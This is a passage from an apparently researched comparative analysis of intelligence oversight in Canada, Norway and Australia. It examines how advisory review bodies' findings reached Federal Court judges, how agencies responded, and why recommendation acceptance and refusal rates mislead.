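NSIRA can find that an agency broke the law, as it did in the electronic device case, but it cannot order the agency to do anything about it. Parliament created NSIRA in 2019 to replace the Security Intelligence Review Committee (SIRC), which reviewed CSIS, and the CSE Commissioner, both of which could also only advise. However, at least three times since 2013, advice from one of these three bodies has reached a Federal Court judge. CSIS needs warrants from that court, so the judge could impose conditions that the review body could not.

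### Full access and no orders

The Intelligence Commissioner reads the papers that a minister relied on, while NSIRA can check an agency's own files to find out what happened afterwards. According to its *2024 Annual Report* (2025), NSIRA may see anything a department holds, including secret material and legal advice, except Cabinet confidences. If CSE keeps the engineer's emails to a foreign official, NSIRA can check whether the analyst had grounds to call them essential.

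NSIRA may review national security work in any federal department. In 2024–25 its reviews covered 13 organisations, including the police, the tax agency and the fisheries department. NSIRA's *Departmental Results Report* for that year lists 87 staff and spending of C$18.8 million, about seven times the Intelligence Commissioner's budget.

After a review, NSIRA sends the responsible minister its findings and recommendations. If it believes an activity may have broken the law, it must send the minister a compliance report, and it sent three in 2024–25. It can also put a special report before Parliament when it considers publication in the public interest. Its first special report, in 2024, covered how agencies had circulated intelligence on Chinese political interference.

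NSIRA's access is also less complete in practice than in law. Its annual report describes inconsistent answers to its requests for information as routine, and mentions institutional resistance to its right of access. Although the agencies are legally required to provide the information, NSIRA has to rely on persuasion to get it, taking problems to senior officials and then to the minister, "with mixed results". In 2024–25, it did not get the access it needed in two areas.

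### What counts as agreement

NSIRA's nine reviews in 2024 contained 67 findings and 45 recommendations. Its public tracker shows how many recommendations it has issued each year and how departments responded. The tracker's "disagree" category also includes "partially agree" and "agree in principle".

If NSIRA recommended that CSE hide the engineer's name in its reports and record every request to see it, and CSE agreed only to record the requests, the tracker would count that answer as "disagree", the same as a flat refusal. The tracker therefore shows a lower rate of agreement than it would if NSIRA counted partial agreement as acceptance. An agency with a high share of "disagree" may still have done much of what NSIRA wanted.

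NSIRA has some reason to be strict, because an agency can reply favourably while committing to very little. In one review of cyber operations, NSIRA published a reply from CSE and Global Affairs Canada, the foreign ministry, about how they consult other departments. Both organizations acknowledged that their current model might need to change and promised to work on a new one "over time as needed".

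The CSE Commissioner used a much more generous measure, which counted unfinished work along with completed work. In an undated edition of its *Update on CSE Efforts to Address Recommendations*, the Commissioner's office reports that CSE had "accepted and implemented, or is working to address" 157 of 166 recommendations since 1997, or 95%. That total includes five recommendations the office had made that same year. CSE was still working on 16 recommendations, so it had completed at most 141, or 85%. It had finished only two in the past year.

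NSIRA does not yet have a good public measure of implementation either. NSIRA says on its website that it tracks implementation on an ongoing basis, but its 2024 annual report describes internal tracking tools still in development. It had also begun reviews to check what agencies did about earlier recommendations. For now, the tracker shows how often departments say they agree, and readers have to follow individual recommendations to learn what the departments did.

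### A refusal that nobody could settle

In the same review of cyber operations, NSIRA made a recommendation that CSE and Global Affairs Canada rejected outright. CSE may conduct active cyber operations, which interfere with foreign adversaries, and defensive ones, which protect important Canadian systems. If CSE disables a foreign server because it expects an attack from it, the operation has features of both. NSIRA recommended that the two organisations develop a threshold for distinguishing an active operation from a "pre-emptive" defensive one, and that CSE describe this threshold to the defence minister in its authorizations.

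CSE and Global Affairs Canada replied that they could not agree because the CSE Act does not provide for pre-emptive defensive operations. They may well be right about the wording of the act. But CSE could still face the situation that worried NSIRA, and neither body said which rules CSE would then follow.

NSIRA could publish the disagreement but could not take it to anyone with the power to settle it. The minister authorizes these operations, and neither a judge nor the Intelligence Commissioner has to approve them. By contrast, CSIS has to return repeatedly to the Federal Court for permission to tap phones.

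### The missing allies

When CSIS asks for a warrant to tap someone's phone, the hearing is secret and nobody appears on that person's behalf. Canadian law therefore imposes a duty of candour on CSIS, which requires it to tell the judge every relevant fact, including facts that weaken its case. If CSIS leaves something out, the judge has little chance of noticing.

In 2007 CSIS asked for a warrant to intercept the communications of targets abroad. A CSE official, James Abbott, explained that CSE would ask allied agencies to help. Justice Edmond Blanchard refused, because the CSIS Act did not allow the court to authorize spying that would violate another country's sovereignty. In January 2009 CSIS tried again, proposing that Canadian agencies intercept foreign communications from inside Canada. Abbott gave evidence again but did not mention the allies. Justice Richard Mosley granted the warrant.

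Mosley issued his detailed reasons on 4 May 2009. According to his later judgment on the affair (Mosley 2013), the first request for an ally's help with a target of such a warrant came three days later. These requests became normal practice, and CSIS did not mention them in any of its later applications.

The CSE Commissioner, Robert Décary, examined several of these warrants and concluded that CSE had acted lawfully, but he recommended that CSE advise CSIS to give the court more evidence about the help CSE might provide. The defence minister accepted the recommendation, and CSE raised it with CSIS. This would be a success in a count of accepted recommendations, which would leave out what happened next.

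But Décary's public report came out in late August 2013, and Mosley read it. On 26 August he ordered lawyers for both agencies to appear and say whether the missing evidence would have mattered to the warrants. Abbott testified that he had "crafted" his 2009 evidence with lawyers so that it left out the allies.

The government argued that the allies' role was irrelevant because the court had no authority over foreign agencies. Mosley disagreed. A judge may grant a warrant only if other methods of investigation are unlikely to be enough. If CSIS believed it could have allies intercept the same person's calls without a warrant, a judge might have concluded that it did not need one. An ally given the engineer's name could also use it for its own purposes, and might detain her. Mosley found that CSIS had deliberately withheld the allies' role from the court and had used the warrants as "protective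 cover for activities that it has not authorized".

The review bodies had seen the practice without recognizing what was wrong with it. Décary had accepted the government's view that the law could permit the allies' help. SIRC reported in October 2013 that CSIS used allied agencies in almost every case under the new power, which by then covered 35 warrants and seven supplementary ones. Mosley thought SIRC wrongly believed the warrants authorized this. The reviewers knew more than Mosley about what the agencies were doing, but he knew what the agencies had told him. He needed Décary's report to see that the agencies' conduct did not match what they had said.

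Mosley ordered CSIS to disclose in future applications any requests for foreign help and their results. Each warrant also had to state that it did not authorize a foreign agency to intercept a Canadian's communications on CSIS's behalf. He expressed no opinion on the information CSIS had already obtained, so the judgment did not require it to delete anything. The government appealed, but the Federal Court of Appeal found no error in his conclusion on candour, according to the headnote of *X (Re)* (2015), which was decided in 2014 and reported in 2015.

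Mosley had pointed out that Parliament could give the court the power it lacked, and in 2015 Parliament did so. A judge may now authorize CSIS to investigate threats outside Canada regardless of foreign law. An engineer who travels abroad now has a judge assess whether CSIS may spy on her there, but CSIS can also get permission for things the court had to refuse in 2007.

### Ten years of other people's data

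The second case began with a recommendation that CSIS rejected. If CSIS tapped the engineer's phone under a warrant and her dentist called about an appointment, CSIS had to destroy the recording because the call had nothing to do with a threat. But from 2006 it indefinitely kept the data about such calls and sent it to a new analysis centre. The judge described this "associated data", as CSIS called it, as mostly numbers linked to names.

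The judge was Simon Noël, now the Intelligence Commissioner. Noël (2016) found that CSIS had planned to present the programme to the court and ask for its comments. CSIS told its minister in July 2006, but never made the presentation.

In the last minutes of a hearing in December 2011, a CSIS lawyer mentioned some "minor changes" to the wording of warrants. One of them made the duty to destroy a communication apply only to its "content". The lawyer said that CSIS kept the metadata whatever happened to the communication, so CSIS had some basis for its later claim that it had told the court. But the lawyer presented the change as better drafting, and did not name the programme or explain what CSIS did with the data.

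SIRC later studied the programme and recommended that CSIS tell the court about it. CSIS called the recommendation "inappropriate and unwarranted", arguing that judges who issue warrants have no general authority to supervise the agency and that it had already informed them in 2011.

Meanwhile, over six hearings in 2015, Noël asked CSIS how long it kept information about people unconnected to any threat. CSIS got two extensions, then sent a letter in December that did not mention the programme. SIRC's annual report, which contained the recommendation and the refusal, reached Parliament on 28 January 2016. The day after Noël read it, he ordered CSIS to explain in writing how its practice had developed. By late April the government had conceded that it had not fully informed the court.

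Noël ruled on 4 October 2016 that CSIS had kept the data illegally. The CSIS Act lets the agency collect information only as far as "strictly necessary", and he held that this limit also applies to keeping it. He also found that CSIS had breached its duty of candour "again", and wondered whether only a contempt of court proceeding would make the agency take such findings seriously. The public learned of the ruling a month later from reports such as paNOW's *CSIS broke law by keeping sensitive metadata, Federal Court rules* (2016).

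From then on, CSIS had to assess what it collected under a warrant within fixed periods, and destroy both the content and the associated data if they were of no use for the purposes the warrant allowed. Noël also considered ordering CSIS to destroy the data it had gathered since 2006, but decided against it because he was unsure he had jurisdiction and neither side had argued the point. In the Netherlands, the 2017 act explicitly gave the complaints department the power to order destruction, which it used for five bulk datasets.

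CSIS had refused to follow SIRC's recommendation, but the recommendation still led to a ruling that the practice was illegal. Noël probably would not otherwise have found out about the programme at that point, since he had asked CSIS about the subject for months without learning of it.

Noël accepted that the data had produced some useful intelligence, and suggested that the 1984 act was becoming outdated. In 2019 Parliament introduced the dataset rules that he now helps to apply as Intelligence Commissioner. They let CSIS keep some personal data that does not directly relate to a threat, but it needs a judge's authorization to keep a dataset about Canadians. As with the later Dutch law on bulk datasets, the change let CSIS lawfully keep more data if it first sought approval.

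### A judge who could only recommend

In 2020 the advice went the other way, from the court to NSIRA. Intelligence officers sometimes need informants inside violent groups, and dealing with those informants can be a crime. For example, paying a member of a terrorist group may count as financing terrorism. According to NSIRA's press release on the court's ruling, until early 2019 CSIS justified a range of such acts with Crown immunity, the doctrine that some laws do not bind the state.

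Justice Patrick Gleeson found that CSIS had approved operations that were illegal on their face, then used the resulting information to support warrant applications without warning the court that the information was probably obtained illegally. iNFOnews' *Judge calls for review after CSIS fails to flag info likely obtained illegally* reports that the warrants concerned extremism and that he saw the failure as part of a pattern going back years.

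Parliament had already dealt with the underlying legal problem in 2019 by having the Intelligence Commissioner approve classes of crimes that CSIS may commit. NSIRA reviews how CSIS uses this system and published its latest report on it on 1 October 2026. The question left in 2020 was why CSIS and its lawyers kept failing to give judges information the judges needed.

A judge hearing a warrant application is poorly placed to investigate that. He can question witnesses about the application, but the causes may lie in training, in management or in how government lawyers give advice. Gleeson therefore recommended a comprehensive external review. He could not order one, so the review depended on the government's willingness to accept his advice.

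The ruling became public on 16 July 2020. By the next day, the ministers of public safety and justice had referred the matter to NSIRA, according to McGuinty (2020), who chaired the committee of parliamentarians that also reviews national security. The review had already started when the government appealed Gleeson's ruling to the Federal Court of Appeal.

CSIS had also begun to act before the ruling. According to Public Safety Canada's *CSIS Federal Court Decision (En Banc)* (2020), CSIS had commissioned a former deputy attorney general to study how well it understood its duty of candour, and was acting on his findings. Lawfare reported that the CSIS director also pointed to a new unit responsible for disclosure to the court.

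NSIRA's review was at least as critical as the judgment. NSIRA found "an intelligence service and its counsel who struggle to organize themselves" so that they can easily meet their legal obligations, including those to the court. It also found that CSIS had failed to fully professionalise its work on warrants. These were organisational problems that no warrant condition could correct. The findings' effect depended on whether CSIS and the Department of Justice chose to change.

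### The same advice for a third time

During the dispute over informants, NSIRA was finishing a review that made much the same recommendation as Décary and SIRC had. It concerned warrants that let CSIS collect foreign intelligence inside Canada, often with CSE's help. These warrants cannot target Canadians, but if CSIS taps a foreign official's phone in Ottawa and the engineer calls him, it will intercept her too.

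The intelligence report about that call should hide her name, but a department that thinks it needs the name can ask for it. CSIS had told the court in an earlier case that CSE handled such names under "the same stringent internal policies and procedures" as CSIS.

NSIRA found that this was not true. According to the Federal Court (2023), CSE decided on requests under its own rules, often without knowing that the report came from a CSIS warrant. Its analysts generally approved the release of Canadian officials' names, whereas CSIS left that decision to its management. During the period under review, CSE released all 107 identities that departments requested from these reports. The reports went to at least seven departments besides the two that CSIS mostly served.

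NSIRA recommended that the attorney general fully inform the court. It sent its report to the defence minister in November 2020, the minister passed it on to the attorney general, and the court received it on 22 January 2021. In an earlier case, a judge had learned of a problem from a public report.

Chief Justice Paul Crampton took evidence from both agencies and confirmed NSIRA's main findings, but he did not accept everything. NSIRA had read a CSIS directive as giving CSE ownership of the information once CSIS approved a report. Witnesses from both agencies said the directive was wrong, and Crampton held that CSIS remains responsible for everything it collects under its warrants. NSIRA had still exposed an instruction that contradicted what CSIS was telling the court.

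He also found that most of the harm was potential. CSE had generally not released names that CSIS would have kept secret, and the few exceptions were minor or the agencies had corrected them.

CSE began to change its procedure before the court intervened. From 11 January 2021 a supervisor had to approve each release, and from 15 February most decisions went to a senior CSIS official. Crampton attributed these changes to NSIRA's findings. At the end of March he granted new warrants for a shorter period than usual and added a condition that made the new procedure compulsory. CSE and CSIS may now release a name outside the two agencies only with that official's approval and for one of four reasons, such as that the name is needed to understand the intelligence.

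CSIS then broke the condition 159 times in its own reports between April 2021 and June 2022. The judgment attributes this to poor communication, misunderstanding and a lack of technology to enforce the approvals. CSE's reports contained further breaches, but the government has blacked out the number. The responsible official reviewed every case and said he would have approved them all.

If he is right, no department received a name it should not have had. But the condition was meant to make him decide beforehand, and approving a release is easier when refusing would mean admitting a mistake. The binding condition did not secure compliance by itself, but it led CSIS to report the breaches to the court, search for more and promise corrections.

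Crampton was more critical of how long CSIS had waited. NSIRA had met with CSIS in December 2019, and he found it hard to believe that CSIS did not understand the problem then or in the months that followed. In 2016 its director had promised to tell the court about issues from such reviews as soon as they came up, without waiting for the final report. CSIS broke that promise and its duty of candour by staying silent until January 2021. Crampton added that the court now seemed to be getting such information sooner.

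### Agreement and effect

| | CSE Commissioner, 2013 | SIRC, report tabled in 2016 | NSIRA, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the judge should hear about | CSE's help with warrants, including requests to allies | Metadata that CSIS kept | CSE's release of Canadians' names |
| Official response | Minister accepted | CSIS refused | Attorney general gave the report to the court |
| How the judge found out | He read the public report | He read the public report | He received NSIRA's report |
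| What the court changed | Disclosure to judges and a limit in each warrant | CSIS could no longer keep the data | Senior approval for each release |
| Order to delete older data | None | None | None |

The official response to each recommendation was a poor predictor of its effect. The minister accepted the first and CSIS rejected the second, yet in both cases the court learned what was going on because a judge read an annual report. Had the two bodies reported only in secret, their advice would probably have reached only the agencies and ministers. Any acceptance rate would count the second recommendation as a failure, although it led to the most far-reaching of the three rulings.

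These cases are better evidence of an effect than an agency's statement that it agrees with a recommendation, because the judges explain how they found out and what they changed as a result. However, the cases are a selection of successes, since a recommendation that should have reached a judge but didn't would not have led to a judgment.

The effect was also narrow. Each ruling corrected the practice at issue, but the court found breaches of the duty of candour in 2013, 2016, 2020 and 2023. CSIS changed how it handled foreign requests, metadata and names more readily than it changed its habit of deciding for itself what judges needed to know.

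### When there is no warrant

The Federal Court could act on these reports because CSIS needed warrants from it. The court could demand an explanation, shorten the next warrant or add a condition. It has less leverage over information already in an agency's files, as Mosley's silence and Noël's doubts about his jurisdiction show.

Much other intelligence work is done without a warrant. For example, CSE collects foreign intelligence for its own purposes under the minister's authorizations. If it wrongly keeps the engineer's emails to the foreign official, there is no judge who gave permission on incomplete evidence and can call CSE back to explain. NSIRA can report the breach to the minister and, in time, to the public.

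The Intelligence Commissioner can fill part of this gap when CSE's authorizations come up for renewal. But as the dispute over publicly available information showed, neither he nor NSIRA can make CSE apply for an authorization it believes it doesn't need.

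## Norway's EOS Committee and Australia's Inspector-General: criticism without orders

In Norway and Australia, advice goes mostly to agency heads, ministers and parliament, whereas in Canada's warrant cases it could also reach a judge. Norway's EOS Committee (the initials stand for intelligence, surveillance and security) and Australia's Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security (IGIS) can both demand secret files and question officials, who are legally required to answer, but they can only criticise and recommend.

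### What the Norwegian committee can see

Norway's parliament, the Storting, elects the committee's seven members for up to four years at a time. Sitting members of parliament and people who have worked in the services are not eligible. Members work part-time, and the chair's workload is about 30% of a full-time job. In February 2025 the chair, Astri Aas-Hansen, left to become justice minister, which made her responsible for one of the services she had been overseeing.

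Norway's EOS Committee oversees PST, the domestic security service, which belongs to the police, and the Norwegian Intelligence Service, which collects foreign intelligence under the defence ministry. It also oversees the authorities that grant security clearances.

The EOS Committee's *Annual report for 2025* (2026) describes the committee's legal powers in an appendix. The committee may demand access to archives, registers and premises, and it can search the services' systems directly without telling them what it is looking for. Current and former officials must give evidence, but a court cannot use that evidence against them in a criminal case without their consent.

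The committee's one binding power over the services is to decide what it will examine. A service head who objects can lodge a protest, which the committee must publish with its annual report, but the inspection goes ahead. However, the committee may not demand ministries' internal documents, and it has no access to one category of the Intelligence Service's secrets.

Norway's EOS Committee can criticise an intelligence service but can't make it change anything. The head of the service can respond before the committee criticises it. The committee can then take the matter to the ministry, include it in the annual report or send parliament a special report.

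The committee also can't tell a complainant much. Suppose the engineer lives in Oslo and suspects that PST is tapping her phone. The committee can investigate, but it is allowed to tell her only whether her complaint gave valid grounds for criticism. If it thinks she deserves a fuller explanation, it has to ask PST, whose decision on secrecy is final. PST turned down one such request in 2025.

### Ten criticisms and what followed

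The committee carried out 18 inspections in 2025, and concluded 35 complaints and 34 cases it had opened itself. Counted by the body criticised, the complaints led to 21 criticisms, at least 20 of them about security clearances. Criticism of surveillance and data handling came almost entirely from the committee's own investigations. The annual report describes ten such matters at the Intelligence Service and PST:

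| Service | What the committee criticised | What the service did |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Service | Storing email subject lines in bulk | Stopped and deleted the dataset |
| Intelligence Service | Running a test on real cable data | Introduced new controls |
| Intelligence Service | Processing confidential lawyer–client information without the required decision | Said it would delete the information |
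| PST | Not telling a court that a hidden camera covered a social meeting place | Explained to the committee why this was necessary |
| PST | Keeping metadata on hundreds of lawyer–client conversations | Deleted it |
| PST | Missing the five-year review of about 6,500 registrations | Cleared the backlog by December |
| PST | Again failing to review data on people who had given it information | Fixed the fault and promised new procedures |
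| PST | Again failing to review data on people who had died | Fixed the fault |
| PST | Putting information about a former source on its intranet | Removed it after a second intervention |
| PST | Handling two errors in covert surveillance too slowly | Corrected both, one after more than two months |

In nine of the ten cases, the service corrected the problem or promised to. The exception is the hidden camera case, in which PST gave the committee the justification it should have given the court. The annual report doesn't mention PST going back to the judge.

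Earlier attempts at some of these corrections had failed. The committee criticised PST in 2016 for keeping data on people years after they died. PST introduced a program in January 2017 to flag such entries, but a fault caused it to miss some, and the committee found new cases in 2025. A 2017 list of remedied breaches would have included this one. The intranet article was still online two months after PST said it took the matter seriously, and the committee learned this only by checking again.

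A binding order would not necessarily have worked better in these cases, since PST agreed with the criticism and its software was at fault. An order might not have sped up security clearances either, because it would not have supplied more case officers. In March 2024 the committee criticised the Armed Forces Security Department for taking so long to vet conscripts with ties to other countries. The armed forces cancelled 115 call-ups that year because the vetting was unfinished, and 105 in 2025. Parliament unanimously asked the government for measures to shorten clearance cases, but the department's average time for a positive decision rose from 55 days to 63.

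The National Security Authority, which hears appeals about clearances, disagreed with the committee in one case. The committee found that the authority had counted a person's lawful social engagement in its assessment and had left apparent inconsistencies in the person's statements unresolved. It said the authority should reconsider, but the authority refused. After the committee pointed out that parliament expects services to follow its criticism, the authority reconsidered and reached the same result. The case would count as a success in an acceptance rate, although the person gained only another review.

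### Breaches that the services report themselves

At inspections, the committee asks the services to tell it about their own mistakes, and PST does so regularly. In one case from 2024, PST had started listening to several people under an urgent decision that covered only their past communications data. In another, it had collected such data about a person whom the decision didn't cover. The committee then criticised how PST had handled both errors.

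Self-reporting can also lead to further discoveries. In 2023, PST told the committee that it had failed to review data on many people who had reported something to PST. When the committee checked in autumn 2024 whether PST had fixed this, PST found another fault that was causing the same failure.

An agency probably finds it easier to report its own breaches to a body that cannot order it to destroy anything. But agencies also report breaches to bodies with more power, as CSE did to Canada's Intelligence Commissioner, so the lack of binding power can't be the only reason they come forward. Officials may prefer to report a problem themselves if they expect an inspector to find it anyway, and the committee's direct access to PST's systems makes discovery more likely.

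Self-reporting is least useful when an agency doesn't record something as a breach. In 2025, the EOS Committee asked the Intelligence Service to record unlawful use of an intrusive method even if it produced no information, and to have foreign partners report when they exceed its instructions. Otherwise, if the service asks a partner to stop monitoring someone and the partner continues for a week, Norwegian inspectors may have no way of finding out.

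An agency may also fail to tell inspectors that a system exists, which limits the value of a right to search every system. According to Stortinget (2020), the committee criticised the Intelligence Service for not disclosing a tool that compiled information on counter-terrorism, including about Norwegians who had gone abroad to fight.

### Subject lines from the cable

The committee has a larger role in what Norway calls facilitated bulk collection, in which the Intelligence Service copies traffic from fibre-optic cables that cross the border. The committee continuously checks whether the service follows the rules for this collection, which took effect in October 2023. A court must authorise the copying. The service may then store metadata, such as who sent a message to whom and when, in bulk for up to 18 months, but it needs further permission from the court to search it. It may store the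 content of messages only for specific targets, and only from a date that the court sets. In urgent cases, the head of the service can decide instead of the court.

If the engineer emails a foreign official under the subject line "Drawings for the new pump", the service is allowed to keep the two addresses and the time. The subject line could count as metadata because it describes the message, but it also reveals part of what she wrote. Before the law was passed, an expert committee chaired by Olav Lysne, who now sits on the EOS Committee, had classed subject lines as content. Internet standards treat them as information that accompanies a message, and the service had bought software not designed for Norwegian law.

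On 20 December 2024 the EOS Committee asked the service how it made sure that its metadata contained no content. In January, according to the committee's *Special Report on unlawful data storage* (2025), the service switched off a module that stored subject lines. An internal check in April found two more. From May to August the service kept storing metadata to look for other problems, and found that subject lines were still coming in. It switched off the rest around the beginning of September and deleted the whole dataset in the middle of that month.

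By the time the committee issued its formal criticism on 14 October, the service had already stopped the practice and deleted the data. Nils Andreas Stensønes, who heads the service, wrote that its own internal control had found the problem and that the case showed the system was working. But the committee had asked its question only a few weeks before the discovery. The question may have prompted the discovery, or the service may have been about to find the subject lines anyway.

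Stensønes agreed that the storage was unlawful and that the service should have investigated more thoroughly at the start. He also said that nobody had used the subject lines for intelligence. The service deleted them without counting them first, so the public will probably never know how many emails were involved.

When the report reached parliament, Stortinget's scrutiny committee noted both sides' accounts in February 2026 and recommended no further action.

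### A court the committee can turn to

For cable collection only, the Intelligence Service Act lets the committee ask a court to order the service to stop the collection and delete the data if it finds that the service is breaking the rules. The French commission has a similar right to go to the Council of State. Although the Norwegian committee still can't give the order itself, the service can't simply decline its advice and carry on.

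Neither the special report nor the annual report for 2025 mentions such a request. The committee had little left to ask for on the subject lines, since the service had accepted its view and deleted the data. It could perhaps have gone to court during the summer, while subject lines were still coming in. But the service was already looking for the cause, and said it needed the dataset to find out whether it had stored anything else unlawfully.

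The option could matter more in a dispute about other kinds of data. The service must keep a list of the types of metadata it stores. The committee says that the list is very long, changes often without adequate documentation, and contains too little information to assess every type. It also says that questions about how to interpret the law remain open. The committee must work out what a type of data is before it can persuade a judge that the data is content rather than metadata.

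In a separate challenge to the rules themselves, a group representing publishers told European judges in July 2026 that the act permits disproportionate surveillance and endangers journalists' sources (Newman, 2026, *Norwegian intelligence law allows mass data collection, publishers tell court*).

### PST and the airline passengers

The committee had much less success on airline passenger data. In 2014 it criticised PST in a specific case for collecting information on Norwegians' trips abroad without legal authority, but PST continued to collect such information. Eight airlines routinely sent it their passenger lists, which covered about a million people a year, several hundred thousand of them Norwegian. PST kept the lists for months and could search them. It also had access to the booking system of the airline Norwegian, which let it see information that it would otherwise have needed a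 court's permission to get each time.

According to the EOS Committee's *Special report to the Storting on PST’s unlawful collection and storage*, PST wrote in 2017 that the rules "probably" did not authorise either practice. It then adopted an internal procedure for continuing to collect the data. In September 2019, PST told the committee that its legal authority was unclear. The committee took the matter to parliament that December.

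PST's director, Hans Sverre Sjøvold, responded that the two sides had disagreed about whether the legal basis was sufficient, and The Local reported that PST had relied on immigration law. But PST had doubted its own authority for two years and continued anyway, which makes this more than an ordinary legal dispute.

Parliament reacted quickly. The member responsible for matters involving the committee said parliament should consider a hearing, according to newsinenglish.no's *Parliament reacts to PST’s illegalities*. In a letter of 7 January 2020, the scrutiny committee asked the justice minister written questions, including about PST's conduct after the 2014 criticism (Stortinget, *Vedr. opplysninger om norske flypassasjerer*, 2020).

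By then the collection had continued for five years after the first criticism, and millions of passenger records had passed through PST's systems in the meantime. The committee had access to the facts, a plausible reading of the law and, from 2017, something close to an admission, but it had no way to make PST act on them. This case is stronger evidence for binding power than the email case is against it, because PST wanted to keep the passenger data, whereas the Intelligence Service had no use for the subject lines.

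### When parliament settles the matter

Parliament can resolve a dispute between the committee and a service, but it doesn't always side with the committee. The Oversight Act gives the committee a general right of access. But in 1999 parliament decided that disputes over the Intelligence Service's documents needed a special procedure, because some of the documents could expose human sources, people with roles in preparing for an occupation of Norway, or sensitive material from foreign partners.

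In 2013 the committee asked parliament whether the act now applied in full. Parliament had the question examined as part of an evaluation of the committee, which was finished in 2016. In 2017 parliament upheld the restriction without changing the wording of the act. The committee therefore still may not see "particularly sensitive information", which includes information about some operations abroad whose exposure could lead to deaths or seriously damage relations with another state. The committee is regularly told how much information falls into this category, and can see material once the service no longer considers it that sensitive.

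Parliament had good reasons to protect sources, but the service decides which files the restriction covers, and the committee can't open those files to check.

Another dispute concerned the legal basis for the Intelligence Service's surveillance. In a special report, the EOS Committee (2016) set out the service's legal assessments alongside its own, including on metadata. Parliament dealt with the report in its 2016–17 session. The Norwegian government's *Lov om Etterretningstjenesten*, the 2020 bill for the present Intelligence Service Act, lists a parliamentary resolution from that session as part of its background. The committee's report probably helped bring about the new act, which gave the service clearer limits but also a major new power, bulk collection from cables. The outcome was much the same for the Dutch and Canadian agencies after they lost disputes about stored data.

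Parliament can also leave a disagreement unresolved. With a court's permission, PST may use covert methods such as phone taps to prevent a crime, even when it lacks enough evidence for a criminal investigation. When parliament allowed this in 2005, it expected PST to use the power only as a "safety valve". The committee reviewed recent Oslo District Court rulings and found that 91% of PST's requests were for preventive work. The lawyers appointed to represent the targets objected, wholly or in part, to only 16% of the requests and lost every appeal they brought.

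PST asked the EOS Committee to publish its reply. PST argued that threats had become more serious, that foreign partners often forbid it to use their information as evidence, and that the committee had noted the trend for years without criticising it. These points are reasonable, but they explain PST's departure from what parliament expected and do not disprove it. The scrutiny committee did not take up the question in its May 2026 remarks on the annual report.

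### Australia's Inspector-General

The Governor-General appoints Australia's Inspector-General, a single office holder with staff, on the government's recommendation. The office reviews whether the intelligence agencies act lawfully, properly and consistently with human rights. Because the remit covers propriety as well as legality, the Inspector-General could find that an agency treated the engineer improperly even if it followed every rule in monitoring her.

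The office has its strongest powers when it opens a formal inquiry under the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security Act 1986. It can then require people to produce documents and answer questions under oath, and refusing is an offence. Witnesses can't stay silent to avoid incriminating themselves, although the law limits how their answers can be used against them. If an officer had tapped the engineer's phone without a warrant, the Inspector-General could make that officer explain why. A reviewer who saw only the files might never learn the reason.

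An inquiry by Australia's Inspector-General still ends in a report with recommendations. The agency head must tell the Inspector-General what the agency has done in response. If the Inspector-General considers the response inadequate, he or she can raise it with the responsible minister and report to the prime minister. The Inspector-General cannot order a remedy, so an agency with a minister's support can lawfully refuse to follow the recommendations.

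Most of the Inspector-General's work is routine inspections rather than inquiries. According to IGIS's *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025), the office began 82 inspections that year and completed 74 with findings. Both figures are over four times Norway's 18, but the two countries may not count the same thing, and a long inspection of one database could achieve more than ten short visits. The number of inspections also doesn't measure how many breaches the agencies corrected.

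Secrecy makes that harder for outsiders to establish. IGIS says on its website that it generally can't publish its reports in full, so it puts unclassified summaries in its annual report instead. It publishes complete reports where it can, as it did after a preliminary inquiry into artificial intelligence. A criticised agency therefore usually faces pressure from the Inspector-General, its minister and perhaps the prime minister, but less from the public.

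### Why agencies comply

The Norwegian cases suggest that agencies comply most readily when they agree they were wrong and lose little by correcting the mistake. The Intelligence Service did not need the subject lines, and PST had no stated use for the metadata on lawyers' calls. But PST kept collecting the airline lists. A review body that mostly recommends changes agencies don't mind making will have a high acceptance rate even if it has little influence.

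Publicity can make the committee's recommendations harder to refuse, but the committee doesn't fully control it, because the services decide what is classified. Parliament's leadership also refused to declassify the committee's report on Frode Berg, a retired border inspector who was recruited as a courier for espionage missions in Russia and later imprisoned there. The committee had said that publication would be safe, but a slim majority in parliament upheld the refusal, according to newsinenglish.no.

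Parliament's support seems to matter more, at least in individual cases. The National Security Authority changed its mind about reconsidering a clearance after the committee reminded it of what parliament expected. The table of contents of the EOS Committee's *Årsmelding 2022* lists the deletion of a PST registration "after urging from" parliament. Neither example involved a capability that a service badly wanted to keep.

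Norway's parliament has no systematic way to check whether services follow the EOS Committee's advice. In Stortinget's *Innstilling fra kontroll- og konstitusjonskomiteen om EOS-utvalgets årsmelding 2025* (2026), a minority of the scrutiny committee, from the Progress Party, the Conservatives and the Christian Democrats, wrote that services and ministries do not always act on criticism, sometimes because they disagree with it. These members proposed that the government set up a system showing which of the EOS Committee's proposals it has carried out, will carry out or disputes. Without such a system, nobody can calculate how often the EOS Committee's advice leads to action.

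Fear of stricter laws is harder to detect. Parliament ordered an independent evaluation of the Intelligence Service Act, and the Norwegian government has confirmed that the evaluation will cover the EOS Committee's resources, expertise and powers. A service that ignored criticism during the evaluation would give Parliament a reason to strengthen the committee. But Stensønes also wrote that the subject-line problem might require a change in the law, and he could reasonably hope for a change that made the system easier to run. After the Dutch, Canadian and Norwegian reforms, an agency has at least as much reason to expect new permissions as new restrictions.

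## What refusal and acceptance rates can and cannot show

Refusal rates cannot be used to rank the Dutch TIB, France's CNCTR and Canada's Intelligence Commissioner by strictness, because the three bodies count different things. The TIB's refusal rate is about ten times the CNCTR's, and the Intelligence Commissioner's is nearly four times the TIB's, but these differences don't show which body is stricter. Acceptance and correction rates have the same problem.

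| Body | Headline figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| TIB | 206 of 4,615 refused in 2025 (4.5%); 60 stayed refused (1.3%) | A minister's permission, renewals included |
| CNCTR | 447 unfavourable opinions on about 100,000 requests in 2025 (0.4%) | One surveillance technique |
| Intelligence Commissioner | Agency got less than the minister authorized in 10 of 58 decisions, 2021–2025 (17%) | An authorization that can cover a whole programme for a year |
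| CTIVD | Ministers accepted most of 13 recommendations on bulk data in 2026, wholly or partly, and rejected one | A recommendation |
| CSE Commissioner, replaced by NSIRA in 2019 | 157 of 166 (95%) | A recommendation that CSE had carried out or was still working on |
| NSIRA | 45 recommendations in 2024 | A recommendation; partial agreement counts as "disagree" |
| EOS Committee | Nine of ten matters corrected in 2025, or a correction promised | A criticism of the Intelligence Service or PST |
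| Inspector-General, Australia | 74 inspections completed with findings in 2024–25 | An inspection of any length |

A year-long tap on the engineer's phone would add about four requests to the Dutch total and none to the Canadian one, because in Canada a Federal Court judge decides on taps.

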